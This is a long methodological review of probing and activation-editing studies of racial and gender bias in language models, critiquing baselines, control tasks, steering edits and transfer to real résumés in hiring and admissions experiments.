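How much a probe can outperform a text classifier depends largely on the type of demographic cue in the contrast set. If one text in each pair contains "Black" and the other "White", a classifier that counts words gets everything right, so a probe cannot do better. Names held out of training are more useful. Word counts from the training names don't help classify an unseen name such as Tanisha, so the text classifier has to rely on spelling. A probe that does much better is probably using associations the model learned between names and groups. The text classifier should also get each name's token count, because a probe could exploit that count without any information about race.

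A probe that scores below the floor may still read information that the wording lacks. The activations at a single token may have lost some of the wording and gained other information, and the loss and gain can cancel out in the total score. To check, a researcher can compare a classifier trained on the text features with one trained on the text features plus the activations. Garg did this with a model trained on the board game Othello. A linear classifier predicted the colour on each square with 76.8% accuracy from where each disc was first placed, 74.5% from the activations, and 76.7% from both. The activations therefore added nothing to the linear classifier. Nobody has reported this test for Chen's probes.

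### Testing on another generator's text

If a probe depends on a generator's writing style, it should do worse on text from a different generator. Garg trained the text classifier on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations generated by Llama-2-Chat. The floor dropped to between 0.76 and 0.90 for the three attributes with data from both generators. Education was excluded because the released data had no Llama-2-Chat conversations for it.

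Garg attributes part of the drop to the generators' styles. This fits the results for age and socioeconomic status, where the classifier scored 5 to 7 points higher on Llama-2-Chat text when it was trained on Llama-2-Chat text instead of GPT-3.5 text. It fits gender much less well, because the classifier scored 0.77 when trained on Llama-2-Chat text and 0.76 when trained on GPT-3.5 text. Llama-2-Chat's conversations apparently contain fewer clues to gender. The classifier trained only on Llama-2-Chat text may also have had less text to learn from, which would hide some of the effect of style.

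The lower floor is useful because it leaves more room for a probe to score above it. If a gender probe trained on GPT-3.5 conversations still scored 0.94 on Llama-2-Chat's, its normalized score would be 0.18 / 0.24 = 0.75, and a single point of error would no longer matter much. But no scores have been published for Chen's probes on this split, so we don't know whether they would stay high or fall as the text classifier's did.

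*Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* (2026) compares probes with text-based baselines, using 903 model-written prompts about decisions in 15 high-stakes domains. Some prompts mention a person's demographics only as administrative background, while others subtly present them as relevant to the decision. On text from a different generator, probes distinguished the two kinds with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Word counts scored 0.82 and sentence embeddings 0.71 to 0.72. The probes therefore closed about 61% (0.11 / 0.18) of the gap between word counts and a perfect score.

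This is the best evidence so far that a probe on synthetic demographic prompts can pick up more than the wording. The label describes how a prompt uses demographic information, not which group the person belongs to, so the result does not show that models represent anyone's group. There were also only 903 prompts, and more training data might raise the word-count score.

Changing the generator does not remove stereotypes that both generators share. For example, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat may both write about women who shop for dresses. A harder test uses texts in which the obvious cues suggest the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes that predict which capabilities a query requires, using 220 queries with misleading wording. The probes got all three parts of the label right for 60% of the queries, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. An equivalent test for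 gender would use a conversation in which a woman asks about camping and says she owns no dresses, while some other part of the conversation establishes that she is a woman. Without such a clue, the text does not contain the answer, and a wrong guess reveals little about the model's ability to infer gender.

### Control tasks with random labels

A probe can also score well by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with a control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The real task was to label each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

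Selectivity is the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was far better at memorising, so its high score on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. Limiting the network to 10 internal units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy.

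The equivalent control for a contrast set is the random split of names described earlier, in which each name keeps its label in every scenario. Reshuffling the labels separately for each prompt makes the control much easier to pass, because recognising a name no longer helps the probe. A control score clearly above chance on unseen names suggests a leak between the training and test data.

Passing a control task with shuffled labels doesn't show that a probe reads more than the wording. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), probes identified which of ten emotions a text described. The best probe reached 63.6% accuracy, while one trained on shuffled labels reached 10.6%, close to chance. But a text classifier using only word counts reached 54.6%, most of the best probe's accuracy. Chen's probes could pass a random-label test just as easily, because the words in their conversations predict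 the labels.

Selectivity is also an unreliable way to compare layers or models. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a model with random weights, and accuracy fell substantially. The control score therefore depends both on the probe's capacity to memorise and on how easily it can recognise words from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random labels can produce a fairly trivial task that does not resemble natural language. Despite both criticisms, control tasks can still serve their simplest use, checking whether a particular probe could have got its score from memory.

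Shuffled labels also show how much scores vary by chance. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on pure noise, where a test at the 5% level should give a false alarm 5% of the time. When they treated five repeats of the same cross-validation as independent, the false alarm rate was 22% to 37%. Repeating an analysis on the same texts with a new random seed does not provide new evidence.

### The order in which to run the baselines

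The cheap baselines come first, because they can show that a dataset is unsuitable before anyone computes activations.

1. **Majority guess.** Work out the score for always naming the most common group. In a balanced contrast set this is chance, but in a user study it can be very high. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both this score and a text classifier.

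2. **Text floor.** Train classifiers on words, word pairs, character sequences and length, using the same training and test texts as the probe. Choose the best one on separate validation texts. Repeat with parts of the input, such as the user's turns alone, to find where the cue is.

3. **Ceiling and headroom.** Estimate how many texts contain any usable cue and how many labels are wrong. If the floor is already close to the ceiling, change the dataset. Hold out names, remove stated attributes, or stop telling the generator to make the attribute show.

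4. **Random labels.** Assign them to whole names and train the same type of probe. If it does nearly as well on familiar names as it does with the real labels, use a simpler probe or more names.

5. **Activations with little or no processing.** Train the probe on the model's initial token lists, before the first layer, and on a copy of the model with random weights. In *From Encoding to Generation*, the probe on the initial lists scored 54.5%, the same as word counts to within a tenth of a point.

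6. **The probe itself.** Compare it with the floor on identical test texts, and resample whole names or scenarios to get a margin of error for the difference. Report the raw scores first. If the headroom is below about 0.1, leave out the normalized score, since one point of accuracy would change it by more than 0.1. If the probe does not beat the floor, check whether adding activations to the text features helps.

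7. **A different generator, then misleading texts.** Test both the probe and the text classifier on each, without retraining. If the text classifier falls well below chance, its cues have reversed, and Garg advises against calculating a normalized score. Compare the raw accuracies instead.

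## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A probe can beat the text floor even if what it reads has no effect on the model's answers. Suppose a model decides by taking the dot product of its last-token activations with a fixed weight vector *r*. Moving the activations by an amount α along a direction *u* changes the result by α(*r* · *u*). If *r* · *u* is zero, the groups can be far apart along *u* without affecting the decision. A real model's later layers are much more complex, but a direction can also have no effect on their output.

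Training can also lead a model to compute things that a particular question doesn't need. The name "Lakesha" helps predict that the next pronoun will be "she", so a model trained to predict text may encode the name's gender even in a prompt that ends in "Yes" or "No".

Inspecting a probe's weights does not show which information the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a probe for true and false statements into sparse autoencoder features and switches some of them off. Switching off features chosen partly for how active they were changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as switching off the features that best matched the probe's direction.

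### Four ways to edit an activation

To test whether the model uses the direction *u*, a researcher runs a prompt up to some layer, changes the activations *h* there, and runs the remaining layers to get an answer. If *u* has length 1, then *u* · *h* is the projection of *h* onto *u*, the same number used earlier as a prompt's score. The common edits differ in how they change this number.

Adding a direction, or steering, raises the projection by α:

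*h*′ = *h* + α*u*.

Projecting the direction out sets the projection to zero:

*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u*.

Affine editing sets it to a chosen value *b*, usually the midpoint between the groups' average activations *m*₁ and *m*₂:

*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h* − *b*)*u*, where *b* = ½(*u* · *m*₁ + *u* · *m*₂).

An interchange gives a target prompt *t* the projection of a source prompt *s*:

*h*ₜ′ = *h*ₜ − (*u* · *h*ₜ)*u* + (*u* · *h*ₛ)*u*.

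Steering shows only that later layers respond when activations are shifted along *u*. The other edits better test whether the model uses *u*, because they remove or replace differences that the model itself produces.

Projecting out the direction sets each prompt's projection to zero, which may not be a neutral value. If White-associated names project to 102 and Black-associated names to 100, the edit moves every prompt to a value that the later layers don't normally receive. In preliminary tests, Karvonen and Marks found that this edit left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers, although it worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B. Gemma-3's exceptionally large activations may explain the failure. Karvonen and Marks instead used affine editing at every layer and token.

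Their formula edits race and gender together by subtracting one term for each. This puts both projections exactly at their midpoints only if the two directions are perpendicular. If the directions overlap, the gender term also shifts the race projection, so treating the two directions as a single subspace is cleaner.

### An edit by hand

In the earlier example, the mixed direction was *u* = (0.8, 0.6), with race as the first coordinate and social class as the second. If the White-associated names average (2, 1.5) and the Black-associated names average (0, 0), these averages project onto *u* at 2.5 and 0, so the midpoint is 1.25.

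An activation of (1, 3) has a projection of 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6. Affine editing has to lower it by 2.6 − 1.25 = 1.35, so it subtracts 1.35 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.08, 0.81) and leaves (−0.08, 2.19). The other edits work the same way:

| Edit | Change along *u* | (1, 3) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2.5*u* | +2.5 | (3, 4.5) |
| Project out | −2.6 | (−1.08, 1.44) |
| Affine edit to 1.25 | −1.35 | (−0.08, 2.19) |
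| Interchange with a source at (0, 1) | −2.0 | (−0.6, 1.8) |

Every edit changes the class coordinate. The affine edit also changes the race coordinate unnecessarily. That coordinate was 1, halfway between the groups' values of 2 and 0, so an edit along the pure race direction (1, 0) would have left this activation unchanged.

This can mislead a researcher about what the model uses. Suppose the model's decision depends only on class. Before the edit, the groups differ by 1.5 on the class coordinate, so their outcomes differ. The affine edit moves both group averages to (1, 0.75), and the gap in outcomes disappears. The researcher would conclude that the model had been using race. Repeating the edit with the direction from lists matched on class, (1, 0), would reveal the mistake, because this model's decisions would not change.

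The edit also fails to remove race completely. Two names of the same class that differ by 2 on race still lie 1.2 apart afterwards, along the direction perpendicular to *u*. In a real model, an edit can change the output and still leave the attribute easy to recover. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested this by training new probes on Llama-2-7B after steering gender. The probes recovered the original gender 78.1% of the time without any edit and 89% to 99% of the time after three standard edits, even though those edits made words of the other gender more likely in 81% to 93% of cases. Recovery probably rose because the edits push male and female texts in opposite directions, and probes can detect the push. The paper's own method lowered recovery to 63.3%, but it also reduced the probes' accuracy on a person's profession from 56.2% to 49.5%.

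### Searching for a subspace by interchange

The directions so far come from group labels, and the researcher tests them afterwards. Nguyen and Tan instead searched for the part of the activations that reproduces the effect of changing a name. Their method, distributed alignment search, works as follows:

1. Take a source application and a target application, such as Connor's and Lakesha's. Their qualifications may differ.
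2. Write Connor's name into Lakesha's application, leave her qualifications as they are, and record the model's answer. The intervention should reproduce this answer.
3. Run Lakesha's original application. At one token and layer, replace the part of her activations that lies in a candidate subspace *R* with the same part of Connor's:

*h*ₜ′ = *P*⊥*h*ₜ + *P*_R *h*ₛ.

Here *P*_R keeps only what lies in *R*, and *P*⊥ keeps everything else.

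4. Adjust *R* over many pairs until the answers from step 3 match those from step 2 as often as possible.

The measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the two answers match:

accuracy = matching answers / all pairs.

Nguyen and Tan balanced the test so that a new name changes the answer in about half the cases, so an intervention that did nothing should score about 50%. Gemma 2B reached 85% on admissions decisions and 84% on hiring decisions at the last token of the prompt, but at most 66% at the last token of the name. A small LLaMA model reached at most 72% anywhere.

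These scores are good evidence that the model uses the subspace, because both the swapped activations and the answers to be matched come from real prompts. Calling it a "race subspace" slightly overstates the result, because the search is for a subspace that reproduces the whole effect of replacing one name with another, including any effect of class, gender or spelling. Swaps between two names of the same race would show how much of the subspace concerns race. A random subspace of the same size is also a necessary comparison, because 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions is a large enough space that a search might find something in it that changes the answer. On the tasks used for training, Nguyen and Tan's subspaces did beat their baselines.

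### An accurate map with little effect on the answers

A model might represent groups accurately without using that information. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) tested this by comparing Mistral-7B's activations with surveys from the Pew American Trends Panel. The study covers 169 pairs of attributes, such as Asian and Hindu, or aged 18–29 and Democrat.

For each pair of groups, Robbani measured how differently real respondents answered up to 300 questions. Robbani also measured the distance between the model's activations for short prompts describing both groups. If the two measures rank the pairs in a similar order, the model represents groups as similar or different in much the same way as their real answers do. Robbani made this comparison at 1,089 places in the model, including every attention head (a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones). The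 best of so many places will look good partly by luck, so the correlations below come from prompts or groups not used to choose it.

To test whether the model uses the direction, Robbani took the output of all 32 heads in layer 11 at the token stating the group and replaced it with the output for another group. If the swap works, the model's predicted survey answers should move towards the other group's real answers. The "room to move" column shows how far they shift when the prompt itself states the other group. The last column shows the probability of getting an effect this consistent by chance.

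| Attributes | Match with survey | Room to move | *p* for the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 0.0165 | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 0.0194 | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 0.0020 | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 0.0032 | 0.11 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 0.0176 | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 0.0026 | 0.27 |

Only the combination of race and ideology passes after correction for the number of tests, even though its map is among the least accurate. For this combination, the swap produced 42% of the possible shift.

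Edits had little room to change the predicted answers for any type. Across the types first tested, even replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the answers by less than 2% of their total error. For religion and party the shift was close to zero, so no edit could have shown much. The fair comparison is between education and income and race and ideology, two types with similar room, enough to show an effect. Edits had no detectable effect for education and income, which has a good map, but a clear effect for race and ideology, which has a poor one. This supports Robbani's conclusion that an accurate map does not imply that the model uses the direction, but it is only one comparison in one model.

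The model might also encode education and income in several layers at once, so that editing one layer changes little. Robbani has not tested this for that pair of attributes. Or the map might weaken once the prompt contains a question. For education and income, the match at one head fell from 0.67 to 0.10 when Robbani measured it in the prompts used for answering. When Robbani remeasured the maps this way, their accuracy still did not predict their use, but six types of group are too few to estimate that relationship well.

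Swapping the output of that head alone, number 16 in layer 11, never produced a significant shift in the right direction, even though the head matched the survey for all six types. For race and religion, the swap moved answers away from the other group's real answers, and did worse than swapping a random head in all 12 pairs of groups tested. Damage to the activations doesn't explain this, because when Robbani scrambled the order of the replacement values, the answers moved twice as far but in no consistent direction.

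### Steering a model whose decisions are already equal

Tripathy and Buckmann found no difference in mortgage approvals between applications with Black-associated and White-associated names. They then multiplied the average difference between the two groups' activations by 5 to 40 and added it to the activations of single applications. In some conditions, this reversed nearly all decisions at sensitive layers. In Gemma-3, pushing White-associated applications towards the Black average had a strong effect, and the reverse had a much weaker one. Qwen2.5 showed the opposite asymmetry.

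They conclude that the hidden difference is relevant to decisions and that fair outputs can conceal it. The doses support a more modest conclusion, because even the smallest push was five times the average difference that the names produced. The experiment shows that the later layers can respond to this direction, but the equal approval rates suggest that they do not respond measurably to the differences that names produce. The direction is still relevant to security, because someone with access to the model could exploit it.

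The answer format is another concern because the model had to reply "A" to approve and "B" to deny, so a direction that happened to favour the letter B would look like bias. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tests for this by keeping the intervention fixed and changing which letter stands for which answer. On a dataset of social norms, steering followed the position of the original answer more than its meaning under all five relabellings. Tripathy and Buckmann's direction comes from names rather than answer letters, so it may be less vulnerable, but swapping the letters would be an easy check.

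*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that steering along a direction for expertise changed how often models hired applicants. Applicants' positions along this direction differed by race and gender, but their hiring rates did not differ significantly. The differences in position may have been too small to turn a "No" into a "Yes", or something else may have offset them. Showing that a direction can change decisions and that groups differ along it therefore does not establish that the model's decisions are unequal.

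### Recognising a group and stereotyping it

Shan and Mueller tested whether they could remove a model's stereotypes while preserving its ability to recognise groups. They had Gemma-2-9B label names and professions by race or gender. Names have correct labels, but for professions they measured bias as how far the model's labels were from an even split between groups.

They chose sparse autoencoder features to switch off in two ways. One was to estimate how much the model's answer depended on a feature *f*:

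effect of *f* = log P(answer | *f* present) − log P(answer | *f* set to 0).

The other method was to find features whose activity correlated with the group label, much as a probe would. They took the top 100 features per layer from each method.

Switching off the features that mattered most for labelling names by race cut racial bias about professions by 34.2% and name recognition by only 2.1%. For gender, bias fell by 6.1% and recognition improved slightly. Switching off correlated features worked less well for race, with one such set reducing name recognition by 14.5% with little improvement in bias. The recognition test is essential because a damaged model that labelled professions at random would appear unbiased.

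Name recognition survived when Shan and Mueller switched off these features, which is surprising because they chose the features for their effect on it. The model may have other ways to recognise names. Many of the features responded to formal or technical language rather than to race, which may be why switching them off affected professions more.

Switching off the features with the largest effects worked better than switching off correlated features for race, but worse for education. When the model had to state which degree a profession requires, the first method increased bias by 75.5%, because the model answered "Bachelor's" for too many jobs. The second reduced bias by about 31%. A method that works for one attribute therefore needs to be tested again for each new attribute.

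In *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) edited single neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to the activations in varying amounts. They had three models guess a patient's race from clinical notes that mentioned only a language or country. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The researchers then looked for neurons tied to the wrong answer. They identified "direct" neurons, which promoted words like "Asian", using notes that state a race, and "indirect" neurons, which promoted words like "Vietnam", using notes that only imply one.

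The edit forced the neurons' activations to be negative and made them at least five times as large, a stronger intervention than switching the neurons off. Editing direct neurons eliminated the original wrong answer in all three models. At the lowest dose, Qwen2.5-7B then answered correctly every time, Llama about 80% of the time and Mistral-7B 75%. Editing indirect neurons left some of the original errors in place. The "substantial residual effects" in the paper's abstract therefore include both the errors that remained after the indirect edit and the cases where a model gave a different wrong answer, or none, after the direct edit.

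In Llama, the indirect Asian neurons were more active than the direct ones but influenced the answer less, so here too the strength of an internal signal was a poor guide to how much the model used it. The success of the direct edit has a simple explanation, since suppressing neurons that promote the word "Asian" makes the model less likely to answer "Asian". Testing whether the edit corrects a bias or merely blocks an answer would also require applying it to patients who really are Asian. The samples for Qwen and Mistral were also small, with 36 and 21 errors in total.

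### Erase race or make it clearer?

Most of these edits assume that the bias comes from a representation of race that the model should not use. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, describe a case where the model seems to represent race too weakly. They compared base versions of Llama 3, trained only to predict text, with aligned versions trained further to be helpful and safe.

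Some prompts explicitly asked whether the model agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet", while others asked it to match the words. In the 70B model, alignment reduced biased answers to the explicit questions from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised them on the matching task from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be unbiased. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", only 38.5% of the aligned model's answers were biased.

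One explanation is that the aligned model interprets "black" and "white" as colours. To test this in the 8B version, Sun and colleagues copied the words' activations from the matching task into a question about whether a blank refers to race or colour. This shifted the answer towards colour, while activations for names shifted it towards race. In the base model, the two interpretations were almost balanced.

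They then tried to strengthen the racial meaning. Replacing the words' activations with ones from the prompt "Race: black and white" reduced biased matches from 97.3% to 71.2%. This worked in early layers but had little or no effect in late ones. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treat the words as racial reduced biased matches to 42.4%, and also reduced biased answers to explicit questions. However, when the fine-tuning changed late layers or all layers, about 17% of responses contained no clear answer, compared with 0.7% before. Changing only early layers kept this to 3.7%.

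Sun and colleagues suggest that recognising race triggers the model's safety training. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments did not observe this trigger. The fine-tuning examples also contained statements about racial disparities, so the model may have learned to answer more carefully in general. Pairing the colour black with "guilty" is also arguably not a racial judgement if the model is using "black" only as a colour. Sun and colleagues count an answer as biased whenever people could plausibly interpret it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for harm to readers, but it makes the result less informative about how the model treats people.

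Erasure is easier to justify where race should have no bearing on the answer, as in résumé screening. Later layers cannot use information that an edit has completely removed, and the method doesn't depend on the model detecting that a question is sensitive. Karvonen and Marks found that it reduced bias on real résumés, where instructions against bias had failed.

Erasure is often incomplete and can remove things the task needs. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which concerns medical questions rather than demographics, 88% of the signal for one type of failure overlapped with computation needed for the task. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Some tasks also need the attribute itself. Shan and Mueller give the example of recognising minority names in translation.

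These findings are compatible because the two kinds of bias have different sources. On résumés, the models responded to race when they should not have, while in the matching task the model apparently failed to connect an ambiguous word with race. Running both edits on the same task would show which problem a model has. If removing the race direction makes its answers more biased, its fairer answers depended on recognising race, so removing the direction is the wrong remedy.

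### Controls for an intervention

1. Replace a prompt's activations with its own. The output must stay exactly the same, and if it changes, there is a bug in the code. Robbani ran this check on the first three pairs of each type.

2. Repeat the edit with random directions, matched on how far they move the activations. Matching the length of the directions is enough for steering but not for projecting out, because most activations have only a small component along a random direction. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), removing a gender direction made "female" answers rarer, adding it made them more common, and an equally large random change did neither.

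3. Try a related but wrong direction as well, since a random one is easy to beat. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) studies models that grade text and swaps in the direction for a different type of bias. The wrong direction had 2 to 2.5 times less effect than the right one, but 2.8 to 4.5 times more than a random one. For race, the difference between two halves of a list of Black-associated names, scaled to the same length, would be a good comparison.

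4. Report the overall acceptance rate and the rate for each group. When Nguyen and Tan projected out a random 500-dimensional subspace, their bias score for admissions fell from 13.54 to a perfect 0, because Gemma rejected every applicant.

5. Test unrelated tasks, and at least one task that legitimately needs the attribute. After affine editing, Karvonen and Marks found that scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B but by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings that were unbiased to begin with, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%.

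6. Use several doses, and state them as multiples of the natural gap between the groups. Include a dose of 1, which is the size of change that a name really makes. Larger doses don't simply give larger versions of the same effect. When Robbani multiplied the swap by five, answers moved away from the other group's in all three types tested. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, a factor of 20 made Qwen answer "Unknown" 63% of the time. Even natural cues do not add up neatly. Yan and colleagues found that two demographic cues together changed film recommendations by 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects.

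7. Calculate uncertainty over names or pairs of groups, not over prompts. Robbani's 240 test items per type came from only 12 pairs. For race and religion, the best layer had a *p*-value of 0.0005 when every item counted separately, and 0.122 when each pair counted once.

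## Carrying a direction to other tasks and real résumés

A direction that reduces bias on the prompts used to find it may fail on another task, or on the same task worded differently. Two studies from 2025 tested this and reached opposite conclusions. Nguyen and Tan found that race subspaces from one set of synthetic profiles often failed on another set. Karvonen and Marks computed race and gender directions from short synthetic prompts and used them to remove most of the bias from decisions about real résumés.

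### Race subspaces on new prompts

Nguyen and Tan built an admissions task with 20 American universities and a hiring task with 40 jobs. Each profile combines randomly drawn qualifications with a name from one of four groups (Asian, Black, Latino or White), with 100 names per group. To measure bias, they give a model the same qualifications with a name from each group, count "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0, and compute the standard deviation of the four decisions. The bias score is 100 times the average standard deviation over all profiles. It is 0 if the group never changes the decision and 50 if the model always accepts two groups and rejects the other two.

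In admissions, Gemma 2B accepted 62% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants, with a bias score of 13.54. To reduce the bias, Nguyen and Tan used the race subspace they had found by interchange at the last token of layer 10. They replaced each applicant's activations inside it with the average over a batch of applicants of all races. The score fell to 5.75, and the acceptance rate rose by 5 points. In hiring, the same method lowered the score from 8.55 to 5.31, while telling Gemma not to discriminate raised it from 8.55 to 20.34.

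Even without transfer, averaging gave mixed results on LLaMA 3.2 3B, where interchange had been less accurate. It lowered the model's admissions score from 14.20 to 9.58 but raised its hiring score from 26.79 to 37.84.

The table shows the results of applying Gemma's subspaces to new prompts. The numbers in brackets are changes in the acceptance rate, in percentage points. The last two columns are baselines that use no information about race.

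| Subspace found on → tested on | Bias score before | Race subspace averaged | Random subspace removed | All activations averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions → hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 (+4.3) | 3.95 (+5.7) | 20.67 (−38.1) |
| Free text → bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 (−37.2) | 6.52 (+23.0) | 15.19 (−7.8) |
| Names → stated race | 22.32 | 4.83 (+20.5) | 23.03 (−5.3) | 5.05 (+16.2) |
| Hiring → admissions | 11.91 | 8.32 (+0.4) | 13.32 (−36.8) | 10.87 (+1.1) |
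| Bulleted list → free text | 10.94 | 6.44 (+2.1) | 11.99 (−42.3) | 7.31 (+4.8) |
| Stated race → names | 12.04 | 4.41 (+12.4) | 17.36 (−9.9) | 20.71 (−37.2) |

Transferring the edit from admissions to hiring cut the score by 63%, while removing a random subspace cut it by 46%. Nguyen and Tan count the transfer as a success, but its advantage over a random subspace may be partly luck, because the scores vary from sample to sample. Gemma's unedited score on the original admissions task ranges from 10.94 to 13.54 across the paper's tables.

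The edit seems similarly successful with the bulleted list, where the score fell from 9.50 to 3.11, but Gemma's acceptance rate also fell, from 41% to about 4%. At an acceptance rate of 3.75%, the highest possible score is about 6.5, reached if every accepted profile is accepted for one group only. Before the edit, the maximum was about 48. Relative to the maximum, the bias got worse, rising from a fifth before the edit to nearly half after it.

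Nguyen and Tan's two prompts differ in more than layout, though they describe the switch to a list as a seemingly innocuous change. In the free-text prompt, they tell the model to be "very selective" and give an acceptance rate of 1%, while in the bulleted prompt they ask it to "consider carefully" and give a rate of 20%. The failure could come from the layout or from these other changes. A cleaner test would keep the wording the same and change only the line breaks and bullets.

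Stating the applicant's race changes the task even more, because the label replaces the name and comes after the qualifications instead of before them. Gemma favoured White applicants when race was signalled by names, but when race was stated it accepted only 19% of them, compared with 57% to 71% of the other groups. Averaging the race subspace removed most of this gap, but so did averaging all the activations, which also removes the differences in qualifications at that token. The result is therefore not evidence that the subspace found from names captures stated race.

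Transfer in the opposite direction worked somewhat better. The subspaces from bulleted lists and from stated race both beat the baselines on the original prompt. Nguyen and Tan call it puzzling that transfer between layouts works only one way. None of LLaMA's transfers reduced bias usefully. When Nguyen and Tan applied LLaMA's admissions subspace to hiring, the bias score fell from 27.70 to 0 because the model accepted everyone.

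### Synthetic directions on real résumés

Karvonen and Marks took 111 résumés from information technology workers, gave each a name and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the results below are averages over the four.

Karvonen and Marks found that, with only a simple prompt, none of the four open models they tested favoured either race by more than about 2 percentage points. They then made the prompt more realistic by adding a company name (such as Meta), the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With this context, Mistral Small 24B recommended interviews for 45.5% of Black candidates and 33.9% of White ones. Gaps of 6 to 9 points also appeared in Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Wherever the added context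 induced a bias, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

When Karvonen and Marks deleted the statements about diversity in the text from Meta's careers page, the gaps in the commercial models stayed about the same. The gaps shrank when the models wrote a short justification before answering, but not when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

To remove the bias, they applied their affine edit with one race and one gender direction per layer, scaling each coordinate by its spread. This was possible only for the open models, whose activations they could change. In the table, a positive gap favours Black candidates. The last two columns give changes in percentage points.

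| Model | Race gap from names, before → after | Race gap from colleges, before → after | Interview rate, with names | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −1.0 | −6.8 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −2.1 | +13.5 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 1.0 | +3.6 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The edit also worked when the prompts described General Motors and asked for only the top 10% of candidates. This is much stronger evidence of transfer than Nguyen and Tan's, because the synthetic prompts are about a paragraph long and cover many kinds of decisions, while the test prompts contain full résumés and a page of company culture.

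The paper's claim that bias was "always below 2.5%" holds only for averages over the four instructions, where opposite biases can cancel. With single instructions, the remaining gap reached 4.5 points for race and 5.4 for gender, both in Gemma-3 12B. Each group had about 222 decisions per instruction, so 4.5 points is a difference of about ten decisions. That could be noise, but a company that uses only one instruction can't rely on the average.

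The edit can also equalise interview rates in very different ways. In Mistral, it lowered the rate for Black candidates from 45.5% to 32.7% and barely changed the rate for White candidates. In Gemma-3 12B, it raised both groups to about 67%, from 58.6% for Black candidates and 48.3% for White candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates primarily to correcting bias. This explanation fits Mistral, but correcting a bias doesn't require raising both groups well above the favoured group's original rate, as happened in Gemma-3 12B. Under one instruction in the General Motors test, the edit raised Gemma-3 12B's interview rate from 56% to 80%, which would matter a great deal to an employer who wanted the top 10% of candidates.

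MMLU scores would not have revealed this. Gemma-3 12B lost the most, but a 3.7-point drop doesn't suggest that a hiring model has become much more lenient.

### Colleges as a cue

For the college test, Karvonen and Marks used anonymised résumés and added one line, such as "Active Member, Howard University Alumni Tech Network". All four models favoured candidates from the two historically Black colleges over those from Georgetown and Emory, by up to 7.6 points. This matters in practice because an employer who strips names from résumés will usually leave the colleges in.

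The edit reduced the gap to about 2 points or less, even though the directions came from prompts that mentioned no colleges. Karvonen and Marks consider this their strongest evidence that the models were responding to race rather than to something like prestige. It is a good argument, since there is no obvious reason why editing a race direction would remove an effect of prestige. But their race direction might contain some social class, as directions from names often do, and class is related to prestige. They also report no comparison with random or unrelated directions edited at every layer and token, and such an edit might disturb the model enough to shrink any small gap. In Gemma-3 12B, the gap reversed.

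### What is real about a real résumé

Karvonen and Marks tested real résumés, but they added the names, pronouns and alumni groups themselves. No candidate in the study is known to be Black or White. The rest of each résumé is the same in all versions, and the person who wrote it may not belong to the group the added name suggests.

Inserting names makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the other ways real résumés reveal group membership, such as schools, neighbourhoods, career gaps, volunteer work and phrasing. These can be correlated with qualifications. A test with inserted names shows that a direction carries over to longer and messier text, but not that it removes the effect of everything else in a résumé that signals race.

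Even the résumés are not always from real applications. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) used a public collection of 2,484 résumés, which its uploader describes as examples from a commercial résumé-building site, so they call the résumés realistic stand-ins. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests, comes closer by using anonymised résumés from a job platform for technology workers. But it signals demographics with a phrase placed before the résumé, such as "Arab female software engineer", which few applicants would write.

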